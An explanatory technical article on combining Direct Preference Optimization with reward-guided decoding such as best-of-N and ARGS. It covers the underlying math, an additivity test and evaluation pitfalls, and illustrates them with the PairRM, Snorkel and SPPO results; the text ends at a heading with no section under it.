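# Adding reward-guided decoding to models already trained with Direct Preference Optimization

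## Preference tuning, reward-guided decoding and how to test the combination

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled, and shifts the model's probabilities toward the better responses. Reward-guided decoding uses a numerical score, the reward, when the model answers, without changing the model's weights. For instance, it can draw several responses and return the one that scores highest. Stacking means applying reward-guided decoding to a preference-tuned model. Since both stages usually draw on the same kind of preference labels, the second may add little.

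Both stages are common practice in 2026. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) recommends that most practitioners start with DPO or related methods, using machine-labelled preferences, although reinforcement learning performs slightly better in controlled comparisons. Lambert also notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query, often use techniques related to sampling many answers and keeping the best.

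### From preference pairs to a DPO model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. To turn such comparisons into numbers, the Bradley-Terry model supposes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

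Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, and DPO relies on this. A reward model is a separate model, usually a language model that outputs a single number. Developers fit it to preference pairs so that its scores reproduce the labels.

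In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, developers first fit a reward model and then train the language model π to

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is the model before preference tuning, usually one that has had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), meaning training to imitate example answers. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses that π produces, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a smaller β lets π move further from π_ref.

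This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof starts by moving the penalty inside the average, which gives the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimize. Adding and subtracting log Z(x) then leaves the KL divergence between π and the formula above, minus log Z(x). That last term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals the formula.

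Because of the exponential, β strongly affects the optimal model. If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal model makes the higher-reward response about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. A response that has zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the optimal model, whatever its reward.

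Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes their difference. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can supply, and it yields the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

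loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Training on the DPO loss requires no separate reward model and no sampling from the model. The quantity β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward, so a DPO model and its reference model can together score any response. These scores are determined only up to a constant that differs from prompt to prompt, so they can only be used to compare responses to the same prompt.

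A trained DPO model only approximates π_opt. The loss depends on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and Lambert describes how training often lowers the probability of both, with a larger drop for the rejected one. This can shift probability toward responses that appear nowhere in the data. Many training pairs also come from other models, so the labels may provide little information about the responses the DPO model tends to write. A second stage that scores the model's actual output could, in principle, help with both problems.

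### Where a reward can enter decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and decoding is the procedure that turns its probabilities into text. The simplest place to add a reward is after the model has finished writing. Best-of-N draws N complete responses, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest scorer. In one of Lambert's worked examples, four responses to a prompt have rewards of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-4 returns the first. The average reward would be 0.425 for one response drawn at random from the four, 0.57 for the better of two, 0.65 for the best of three and 0.7 for the best of all four, so each extra sample raises the average by less than the one before.

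*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence from best-of-n sampling as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for four samples and only about 6 for a thousand. This divergence is measured from the model that generated the samples. If that is a DPO model, it has already diverged from the reference model.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, classes best-of-N as a way of using computation at inference time because it changes no weights, although researchers often use it as a baseline for training methods. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) points out that methods that sample and select, such as best-of-N, can do no better than the best candidates the underlying model can write.

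Scoring can also begin before a response is complete. The reward-guided beam search in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) keeps several unfinished responses, extends each with a few candidate blocks of tokens, scores every extended version with a reward model and drops the weak ones before writing the next block. This avoids completing responses that started badly, but it makes scoring harder, since an opening paragraph that looks poor may still lead to a good response. A prefix scorer is a model built to predict the final reward from an unfinished response.

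At the finest grain the reward acts on single tokens. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the k most likely next tokens, append each in turn to the text so far, and choose the token with the highest value of

model's score for the token + w · r(text so far, token)

where w sets the weight of the reward. With log-probabilities as the model's scores, this amounts to multiplying each token's probability by exp(w · r), the general form that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives for the whole family. It has the shape of the DPO solution, with w in the place of 1/β and tokens in the place of responses. The price is up to k calls to the reward model for every token, although in Khanov and colleagues' test with a model of 2.7 billion parameters and k = 10, generation took only 1.9 times as long. Their reward model had learned from comparisons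 of complete responses, and they used it on fragments all the same. Average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, and the text lost coherence when w became too large.

Finally, the model can use the reward to revise its answer. It writes a full draft, receives a score or a written critique, and tries again. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists critiques from the model itself, from separately trained critics, and from tools such as compilers. Revision can produce answers that no first draft contained, but it requires more rounds of writing.

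### The four-cell test

To find out what stacking adds, an experimenter needs four measurements on the same prompts, with the same judge:

| | Ordinary decoding | Reward-guided decoding |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference model** | S_ref | S_dec |
| **DPO model** | S_dpo | S_both |

The gain from DPO alone is S_dpo − S_ref, and the gain from decoding alone is S_dec − S_ref. The stacking gain is S_both − S_dpo, the improvement from adding decoding to a DPO model, and it matters most to someone who already has one. The gains are additive if the stacking gain equals the gain from decoding alone. They are sub-additive if the stacking gain is smaller, which suggests that the two stages overlap, and super-additive if it is larger.

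In a hypothetical example, the reference model scores 5.0, the DPO model 6.0, and the reference model with guided decoding 6.2. If the gains were additive, the DPO model with guided decoding would score 7.2. A score of 6.6 would be sub-additive, because decoding would add 0.6 to the DPO model, half of the 1.2 it added to the reference model. That would still be an improvement, and a developer might gladly accept the extra computation. A score of 5.8 would mean that guided decoding had made the DPO model worse.

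Whether DPO and decoding appear to overlap can depend on the scale used to measure their gains. Suppose the score is the percentage of comparisons won against a fixed opponent, and the reference model scores 20% while DPO alone and decoding alone each score 60%. If the gains added in percentage points, the combination would score 100%, which hardly any real system could reach. In odds, each stage multiplies the starting figure of 1 to 4 by six, and doing so twice gives 9 to 1, or 90%. A 90% result is therefore sub-additive in percentage points but exactly additive in log-odds, the scale of Bradley-Terry rewards. The choice of scale does not affect the sign of the stacking gain.

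Comparing a DPO model with guided decoding on a model without preference tuning measures S_dpo and S_dec but not S_both. Khanov and colleagues published such a comparison in 2024, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a data set of human preferences between online replies. Guided decoding on the SFT model achieved an average reward of 5.98, against 5.65 for DPO and 5.88 for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method. These figures help with choosing a single method, but they are equally compatible with a combined score of 6.5 or 5.5. Even the comparison between single methods is biased toward guided decoding, because the reward model that scored the outputs had also guided the decoder, while DPO had never trained against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* doesn't measure S_both either, because its best-of-N baseline samples from models without DPO training.

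The more recent *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) comes closer to a full test of the combination. Its baselines include the SFT model, the DPO model, and best-of-2 on the DPO model, so they can show a gain from adding best-of-2 to DPO. They lack best-of-2 on the SFT model, which is needed to measure how much of decoding's usual benefit DPO training had already provided. A smaller problem is that the DPO model on its own decodes greedily, always taking the most probable token, while best-of-2 draws its candidates at random from the likelier tokens. Part of any difference between them could come from that change in sampling. A clean test would keep the sampling settings fixed and change only the selection.

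### Who judges the result

The proxy reward is the imperfect score that a method optimizes, and the gold reward is the better score, or the human judgment, that researchers use to check the outcome. If the same reward model plays both roles, researchers learn almost nothing from the check. Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest proxy score, so the average proxy score cannot fall as N grows, even if the answers get worse.

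Scoring the responses with a second reward model is the cheapest remedy. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. By tracking both scores, they could see over-optimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward has begun to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A second reward model can miss faults it shares with the first. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* trains both the DPO model and the reward model that picks answers on the same tenth of the training data, and trains the judging model on the full set. If the people or models that labeled the data favored long or confident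 answers, all three models will have learned that preference.

Language-model judges provide a different source of preference judgments. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives 805 instructions to the model under test and to a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then estimates the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, so a model compared with itself scores 50%. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing how wordy the answers are can easily change the win rate. The baseline model scored 22.9% when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible.

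Their correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length term to zero. Under the same two prompts, the resulting length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena website rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected measure is still somewhat sensitive to length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a single DPO-trained model scored between 23% and 29% on it when only the requested length changed. A gain of a few points from adding reward-guided decoding is therefore weak evidence of better answers if the decoding also changes their length.

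Correcting for length does not remove these judges' other biases. Lambert notes that models such as GPT-4 tend to favour text that resembles their own. Frontier models now label most of the popular preference data sets for DPO, so if the judge and the labeller come from the same family, a higher win rate may partly reflect their shared preferences. Some papers also report wins and ties as a single figure, which can exceed 50% for both of two evenly matched systems. On this measure, Khanov and colleagues' decoder scored 64.33% against greedy decoding over 300 prompts.

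All these scores are proxies for human judgment, but people miss things too. Dubois and colleagues caution that visitors to a site like Chatbot Arena may respond to surface features and overlook factual errors. Human evaluation is also expensive, particularly for small effects. With 805 independent yes-or-no verdicts, the 95% margin of error on one win rate near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points. The test for additivity combines four such rates, which doubles the margin to about 7 points if their errors are independent. Using the same prompts for all four systems usually narrows the margin, but an experiment large enough to detect a gain from stacking the two methods may still be too small to measure how much their gains overlap.

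## What a second reward stage adds in theory

In one idealized case, algebra shows exactly how two reward stages overlap. Suppose DPO training has reached its optimum for some reward r, so that the DPO model gives each response a probability of π_ref · exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to one. Now let the decoder multiply those probabilities by exp(r/α) and rescale again. The parameter α does for decoding what β does for training: the smaller it is, the harder the reward pushes. With ∝ meaning "proportional to", the result is

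π_both ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(r/α) = π_ref · exp( r · (1/β + 1/α) )

A single round of training would reach the same model with a penalty β′ for which 1/β′ = 1/β + 1/α, that is,

β′ = αβ / (α + β)

Reusing the training reward at decoding time is therefore equivalent to training with a smaller β. Setting α equal to β halves the penalty. A weak second stage has little effect. For example, with β = 0.1 and α = 1, the exponent changes from 10r to 11r and the penalty falls from 0.1 to about 0.091.

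*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the optimum as a generalized Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. In this view, stacking with the same reward means updating twice on the same evidence, so the model becomes more confident in the responses that r favors without any new information about them. Stacking can still be worthwhile because nobody knows the best β before training, and α is much easier to change afterwards.

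If one reward r₁ shapes training and a different reward r₂ guides decoding, the two exponents add:

π_both ∝ π_ref · exp( r₁/β + r₂/α )

A single round of training on the weighted sum of the rewards could also target this model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends the formula to any number of models and rewards, multiplied together with adjustable exponents. Putting more weight on r₁ can only shift the odds toward responses that already score higher under r₁, whereas adding r₂ can shift them the other way.

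### Changing β after training

A developer can also move β without a reward model. Solving the DPO optimum for the reward gives r/β = log(π_DPO/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, so the two language models already contain what the calculation needs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, built a method called DeRa on this relation. They proved that the optimal model for the penalty β/λ is

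π_ref · (π_DPO / π_ref)^λ

after rescaling. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model and setting it to 1 gives the DPO model. Values in between imitate a larger β, and values above 1 imitate a smaller one. A second stage that reuses the reward at strength α corresponds to λ = 1 + β/α, so α = β corresponds to λ = 2.

DeRa applies the formula one token at a time. At each step it adds λ times the DPO model's logits, the raw token scores that a model turns into probabilities, to (1 − λ) times the reference model's logits. This is only an approximation, because the exact probability of the next token depends on every way the response could continue. The number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length, as Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Running two models also doubles decoding time and memory.

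Liu and colleagues tested DeRa on models that are small by current standards. For a summarizer trained by reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, raising λ above 1 improved its win rate with a language-model judge. Models retrained with the correspondingly smaller β also improved, so the original penalty had been too strong. The study also included two DPO models. One, a summarizer, did better with λ below 1. The other, Zephyr-7b, is an open chat model trained at β = 0.1. It was tested with λ from 0 to 2 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades, and was already close to its best score at λ = 1. Halving λ lowered that score only slightly, and a version retrained at β = 0.2 kept more of its ability in mathematics.

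This 2024 study covered only two DPO models, and its results gave no reason to push either one further in the direction DPO had already taken it. The approximation also gets worse above λ = 1. In the summarization task, the gap between DeRa and retrained models widened as λ grew, at least when measured by how often each model gave the human-preferred summary the higher probability. *DeRaDiff* (2026) adapts the method to diffusion models, which generate images, and reports that it can replace many of the training runs needed to find a good β.

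### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and both stages have strength 1 (α = β = 1). The first stage multiplies these probabilities by 1, e and e², which gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing by their sum, 1.75, gives the DPO model's probabilities. The second stage repeats the procedure on those probabilities.

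| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference model** | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| **DPO model** | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| **DPO model with second stage** | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 |

Both stages use the same reward, yet the second adds 0.57 to the expected reward, more than the 0.46 that the first added. In the four-cell test this would count as super-additive, because guided decoding on the reference model alone would also have added 0.46. An additive or super-additive result therefore does not prove that the second stage contributes new information.

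The KL divergences are less intuitive. The DPO model is 0.25 from the reference model, and the final model is 0.28 from the DPO model, but the final model is 1.11 from the reference model, about twice the sum. To see why, split the log-ratio that the KL divergence averages:

log(π_both/π_ref) = log(π_both/π_DPO) + log(π_DPO/π_ref)

The total KL divergence averages both terms over responses from the final model. For the first term this gives the second stage's own KL divergence. The KL divergence of the DPO stage, however, averages the second term over responses from the DPO model. That term equals r/β minus a constant, so it is largest for high-reward responses, and the final model writes those more often. Its average therefore rises by the gain in expected reward divided by β:

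KL(both ‖ ref) = KL(both ‖ DPO) + KL(DPO ‖ ref) + (1/β) · (gain in expected reward)

In the example, 0.280 + 0.252 + 0.574 = 1.106. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves a general version that allows any final distribution, so the equation also covers decoders that do not multiply by exp(r/α) exactly.

The extra term matters more when β is small. At β = 0.1, a gain of 0.1 in expected reward adds 1 to the KL divergence from the reference model. Keeping the second stage close to the DPO model therefore does not guarantee that it stays close to the reference model.

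### When the returns diminish

It may seem odd that the second stage gained more than the first. To find the general rule, write s for 1/β and follow the optimal model π_s as s rises:

π_s(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s · r(y)) / Z(s)

Let E_s[r] be the expected reward under this model. The derivative of log Z(s) is E_s[r], so differentiating π_s gives

dπ_s(y)/ds = π_s(y) · ( r(y) − E_s[r] )

A response gains probability exactly when its reward is above the current average. Multiplying both sides by r(y) and summing over all responses gives the rate at which the expected reward grows:

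dE_s[r]/ds = E_s[r²] − (E_s[r])² = variance of r under π_s

The gain from a second stage is thus the area under the variance curve between s = 1/β and s = 1/β + 1/α, so returns rise and fall with the variance. In the example, the variance is 0.33 under the reference model, 0.58 under the DPO model and 0.50 after the second stage, with a peak of 0.60 along the way. At first nearly all the responses are poor, so the rewards vary little. Moving probability toward C increases the variance until C is so common that most rewards are high, and the variance falls again. A third stage of the same strength would add 0.37 and a fourth 0.16.

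Whether the DPO model is before or after the peak depends on the prompt. Differentiating once more shows that the variance changes at a rate equal to the third central moment of the reward, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean. This moment is positive when a few responses score far above the rest. Stronger guidance may therefore bring increasing returns on a hard prompt that the DPO model seldom answers well, but mostly diminishing returns on an easy one.

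Returns always diminish when measured against drift from the reference model rather than the strength of the reward. As s increases, KL(π_s ‖ π_ref) grows at s times the variance, so each further unit of KL divergence adds 1/s = β units of reward, a rate that falls as s grows. In the example, the first stage gained 0.46 in reward for a KL divergence of 0.25, and the second gained 0.57 for a further 0.85.

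Low reward variance also slows training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient of the RLHF objective vanishes when the model's responses to a prompt all have nearly the same KL-penalized reward. Similarly, if DPO has narrowed the model's answers until they all score alike, a decoder gains little from using the reward to choose among them.

### Best-of-N as the second stage

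No decoder can multiply the probabilities of all possible responses by exp(r/α), but a few samples come surprisingly close. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a procedure that draws N responses and then picks one at random, with chances proportional to exp(r/α). The KL divergence between the ideal distribution and this one is at most

log(1 + CV²/N)

where CV is the standard deviation of exp(r/α) among the sampled model's responses, divided by its mean. Applied to the DPO model in the worked example, the bound is 0.15 for 4 samples and 0.04 for 16. Strong second stages need far more samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, a simpler form of the bound is about 0.27/N at α = 1 but about 5,500/N at α = 0.1.

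Ordinary best-of-N always takes the highest-scoring response, so N replaces α as the measure of strength. Gao and colleagues gave its KL divergence from the sampled model as log N − (N − 1)/N, but this is an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model that has two equally likely answers. However many samples it draws, best-of-N can at most return the better answer every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when repeated samples are very unlikely, and too high when the model puts much of its probability on a few responses.

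In the example, best-of-4 sampling from the DPO model raises the expected reward to 1.59. The resulting policy's KL divergence from the DPO model is 0.56, within the bound of 0.64, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.58.

Several results show that best-of-N is an efficient way to use a reward. According to that reward, it beats a single response from the model it samples at most N/(N + 1) of the time, because each of the N + 1 independent samples is equally likely to be the best and N of them belong to best-of-N. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, worked out the highest win rate that any method could reach at a given KL divergence. If rewards are continuous, so that ties never occur, best-of-N comes within one percentage point of that rate. The gap is largest at N = 2 and shrinks as N grows.

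Best-of-N can do worse on expected reward than on win rate, which depends only on how the rewards rank the responses. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* gives a case with three responses, of probability 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and reward 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, where best-of-N stays well short of the best possible trade-off between expected reward and KL divergence until N reaches about 50. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-N and the exact optimum converge as responses get longer, but for a simplified model that chooses every token independently and a reward that adds up token by token. Khalaf and colleagues get nearer to the optimum by drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and adding one. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence of this method is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same expected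 reward. These guarantees all concern the reward used for selection, so they do not rule out over-optimization.

Best-of-N is also a simple example of stacking. Gui and colleagues train a model to imitate best-of-N, so that it needs only one sample per answer. Suppose such a model imitates best-of-4 perfectly, and a developer then applies best-of-4 to it with the same reward. Each of the four samples is already equivalent to the best of four from the reference model, so the combination is identical to best-of-16 on that model, but it needs only four samples at answer time instead of sixteen. The win rate against the reference model rises from 50% to 80% with the first stage and to 94% with the second. Each stage multiplies the odds of winning by four, so the gains add exactly in log-odds, and the smaller second gain in percentage points is not a sign of overlap.

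### What real DPO training leaves undone

By definition, every DPO model is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. If r̂ is that implicit reward and r is the score of a separate reward model, stacking gives the exponent r̂/β + r/α. The ideal case of one reward used twice therefore applies only if r̂ and r agree up to a constant for each prompt. In practice, they can differ for several reasons.

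The most basic gap is that the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the data. In the worked example, suppose the preference pairs compare A with B and never include C. Perfect training then fixes the ratio of B's probability to A's at 0.97, but C can have a probability of 0.001 or 0.9 without changing the loss. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, showing that a minimizer of the DPO loss may behave arbitrarily outside the responses that the data can contain. The gap is most serious when the pairs come from other models. A reward model trained on the same pairs must also extrapolate to C, but it can score C directly before anyone sees it.

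Finite data cause another departure. With enough annotators, about 73% will choose a response whose reward is higher by 1, and the DPO loss is lowest at the matching margin. But many data sets have only one label per pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β, so on that pair alone the optimum would give the rejected response zero probability. This doesn't happen in practice, mainly because training stops early and all pairs share the model's parameters. How strongly a real DPO model favors the preferred responses therefore depends on the length of training as well as on β.

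Training also proceeds unevenly. Kim and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, one training step changes a response's log-ratio in proportion to the response's frequency in the data times the gap between its true chance of winning and the chance the model currently implies. The log-ratio of a good but rare response therefore changes slowly. Similar responses also share parameters, so making one less likely can make the others less likely. When Kim and colleagues took a single training step on one pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. But after a step on a whole data set, many of the chosen responses became less likely too.

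A second stage can only partly fix that last problem. If DPO has cut the probability of an excellent response from 1% to 0.1%, best-of-N needs an average of 1,000 samples to find it instead of 100. But selection can help a great deal if the lost probability has gone to a mixture of good and bad responses.

Finally, human preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. People might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, note that when preferences don't fit the model, the optimum depends on which responses the data collectors sample. Two teams with the same annotators but different samples can then end up with different DPO models. Chen, He and colleagues also study repeated training in which each tuned model helps to supply the next round's data and reference model. In the ideal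 case, k rounds at penalty β with a fresh reference model each time are equivalent to one round at β/k. They prove that real loops can oscillate forever, or collapse onto very few responses, if the updates are too aggressive.

A second reward adds more when its errors are more independent of the first one's. Wang and colleagues derive a formula for this effect, assuming questions with two possible answers and several equally reliable models whose log-odds for the correct answer are normally distributed. If one model alone is right 84% of the time, the formula gives 92% accuracy for two such models with independent errors, but only 85% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. A DPO model and a reward model trained on the same labels are probably closer to the second case, although the failures of DPO described above should reduce the correlation somewhat.

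Even an independent reward has to be informative about the right responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the change that multiplying by an exponentiated reward causes in the average of any other measure g. For a second stage on a DPO model, the change is

covariance of g and exp(r/α) / average of exp(r/α)

with both quantities taken over the DPO model's responses. In the worked example, let the second stage use a different reward that gives 1 to B and 0 to both A and C. It moves probability from A and C to B, and the average of the original reward rises from 0.81 to only 0.89, compared with 1.38 when the decoder reuses the original reward. If g is the gold reward, stacking helps exactly when this covariance is positive. A reward model can rank the reference model's responses well, because it easily tells terrible answers from decent ones, and still fail this condition on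 a DPO model that has stopped writing the terrible ones.

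## Reranking complete responses from a tuned model

Best-of-N is the simplest second stage to add to a DPO model, because it needs only samples and a scorer. Experiments from 2024 with a small scorer called PairRM tested whether the gains from the two stages add up by comparing results with and without DPO, and with and without best-of-N. PairRM was also used to select the DPO model's training pairs, so the experiments come close to the idealized case in which both stages use the same reward.

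### PairRM and Snorkel's three rounds of DPO

PairRM is a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. An ordinary reward model scores one response at a time, whereas PairRM reads a prompt with two responses, y and y′, and outputs a relative score s(y, y′). Its estimate of the chance that y beats y′ is σ(s). Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, describe how to rank K responses by averaging these comparisons:

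score(yᵢ) = [s(yᵢ, y₁) + … + s(yᵢ, y_K)] / K

A response's score therefore depends on its competitors, and a mediocre answer scores well in a poor batch. PairRM's comparisons can also form cycles, in which case no fixed reward r(x, y) can reproduce them. The formulas for using one reward twice then hold only approximately.

In early 2024, Snorkel AI used PairRM to tune Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open chat model. In each round, the developers took 20,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection, sampled five responses to each from the current model, and ranked them with PairRM. They then ran DPO with the top response as chosen and the bottom response as rejected. The tuned model became the starting point for the next round, and after three rounds they released it as Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO.

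When Snorkel AI sampled 16 responses per prompt from the model and returned the one PairRM ranked highest, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 30.22% to 34.86%. That was second place on the leaderboard at the time, behind only GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline. Reranking helped even though the model had already been through three rounds of training on PairRM's rankings. The model had also generated the responses in its own training pairs, so the labels covered the kind of text it produces, which removes one of the main reasons to expect a gain from a second stage.

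### The four cells

Wu and colleagues ran the same reranking on the original Mistral model, which supplies the missing cells. They also report length-controlled win rates.

| | One response | Best-of-16 | Gain from reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length-controlled: reference model** | 17.11 | 22.45 | 5.34 |
| **Length-controlled: DPO model** | 26.39 | 29.97 | 3.58 |
| **Raw: reference model** | 14.72 | 17.94 | 3.22 |
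| **Raw: DPO model** | 30.22 | 34.86 | 4.64 |

Reranking improved the DPO model's length-controlled and raw win rates, and the combination beat either method alone. The gains were sub-additive on the length-controlled win rate, where reranking added 1.8 points less to the DPO model than to the reference model, but super-additive on the raw win rate, where it added 1.4 points more.

Part of this disagreement comes from the percentage scale. On the raw measure, reranking multiplied the odds of winning by 1.27 for the reference model and 1.24 for the DPO model, so the gains were almost exactly additive in log-odds. With length control, the factors were 1.40 and 1.19, which still suggests overlap.

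Length explains some of the rest. DPO increased the average answer length from 1,676 to 2,736 characters, and its own gain was 15.5 points on the raw measure but only 9.3 with length control. Reranking shortened answers by an average of 147 characters for the reference model and 120 for the DPO model. A judge that favors long answers would undervalue these shorter ones, which is consistent with the reference model's gain from reranking rising from 3.2 to 5.3 points after the length correction. But the correction reduced the DPO model's gain from reranking, even though its answers also got shorter. Average lengths cannot explain why, because the correction uses the difference in length between two answers to each prompt.

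Reranking shortened the answers, which is odd because PairRM seems to rank long ones higher. In Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024), the engineer Hoang Tran writes that both the judge and PairRM favored longer responses. The company had asked the leaderboard's maintainers to adjust for length, and the adjustment lowered its best-of-16 score from 34.9 to 30.0. However, PairRM can't be the only cause of the long answers. When Wu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model on PairRM's rankings with several losses, the average answer after three rounds had 2,189 characters with DPO but 2,760 with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared loss.

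The choice of preference labels also affects response length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO on preferences labeled by GPT-4o produced answers about 200 characters longer than DPO on pairs that favored the larger model's response. The paper suggests that the model trained on GPT-4o labels scored poorly on AlpacaEval because the benchmark corrects for length.

The disagreement over additivity may also be just noise. At these win rates, the additivity test on AlpacaEval has a margin of error of up to about 6 points, while the differences to be explained are only 1.8 and 1.4 points. *AdaDPO* (2026) treats a 1.4-point gap between just two models as statistically insignificant on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult queries.

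Results also vary between training runs. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO following Snorkel's set-up, and their final model had a length-controlled win rate of 22.30%, 4 points below Snorkel's. This gap is larger than the gain from reranking Snorkel's model.

### Reranking after each further round

Wu and colleagues' own method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), gives a better idea of whether the gain from reranking wears out. SPPO isn't DPO, but it starts from the same Mistral model and also learns from PairRM's rankings of five samples. For each response it trains on, it pushes the log-ratio between the new model and the previous one toward

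η · (P − ½)

where P is PairRM's estimate of how often the response beats the model's own samples and η sets the size of the step. A response that wins more than half the time should become more likely, and one that wins less often should become less likely. DPO, by contrast, controls only the gap between the two responses in a pair.

| | One response (length-controlled) | Best-of-16 (length-controlled) | Gain | Gain in raw win rate |
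|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before SPPO** | 17.11 | 22.45 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| **After round 1** | 24.79 | 28.71 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| **After round 2** | 26.89 | 31.23 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| **After round 3** | 28.53 | 32.13 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

The length-controlled gain from reranking with PairRM fell after the first round of training and then stayed at around 4 points, while the raw gain was larger after every round than before training. Neither gain shrank with every round, as it should have if training were leaving PairRM less to improve. Reranking helped all the tuned models about as much as it helped Snorkel's DPO model.

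These rows are also stronger evidence that stacking helps at all. A single gain of 4 points is close to the margin of error, but reranking improved all five models (the original, Snorkel's and the three SPPO models) on both measures. The five comparisons are not independent, though, because they share prompts, a scorer and a judge.

Reranking improved the score about as much as two more rounds of training. One round of SPPO followed by best-of-16 scored 28.71%, and three rounds without reranking scored 28.53%. The developer does the extra training only once, but best-of-16 requires generating 16 answers to every query, plus 120 comparisons if PairRM compares each pair once.

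### Was PairRM over-optimized?

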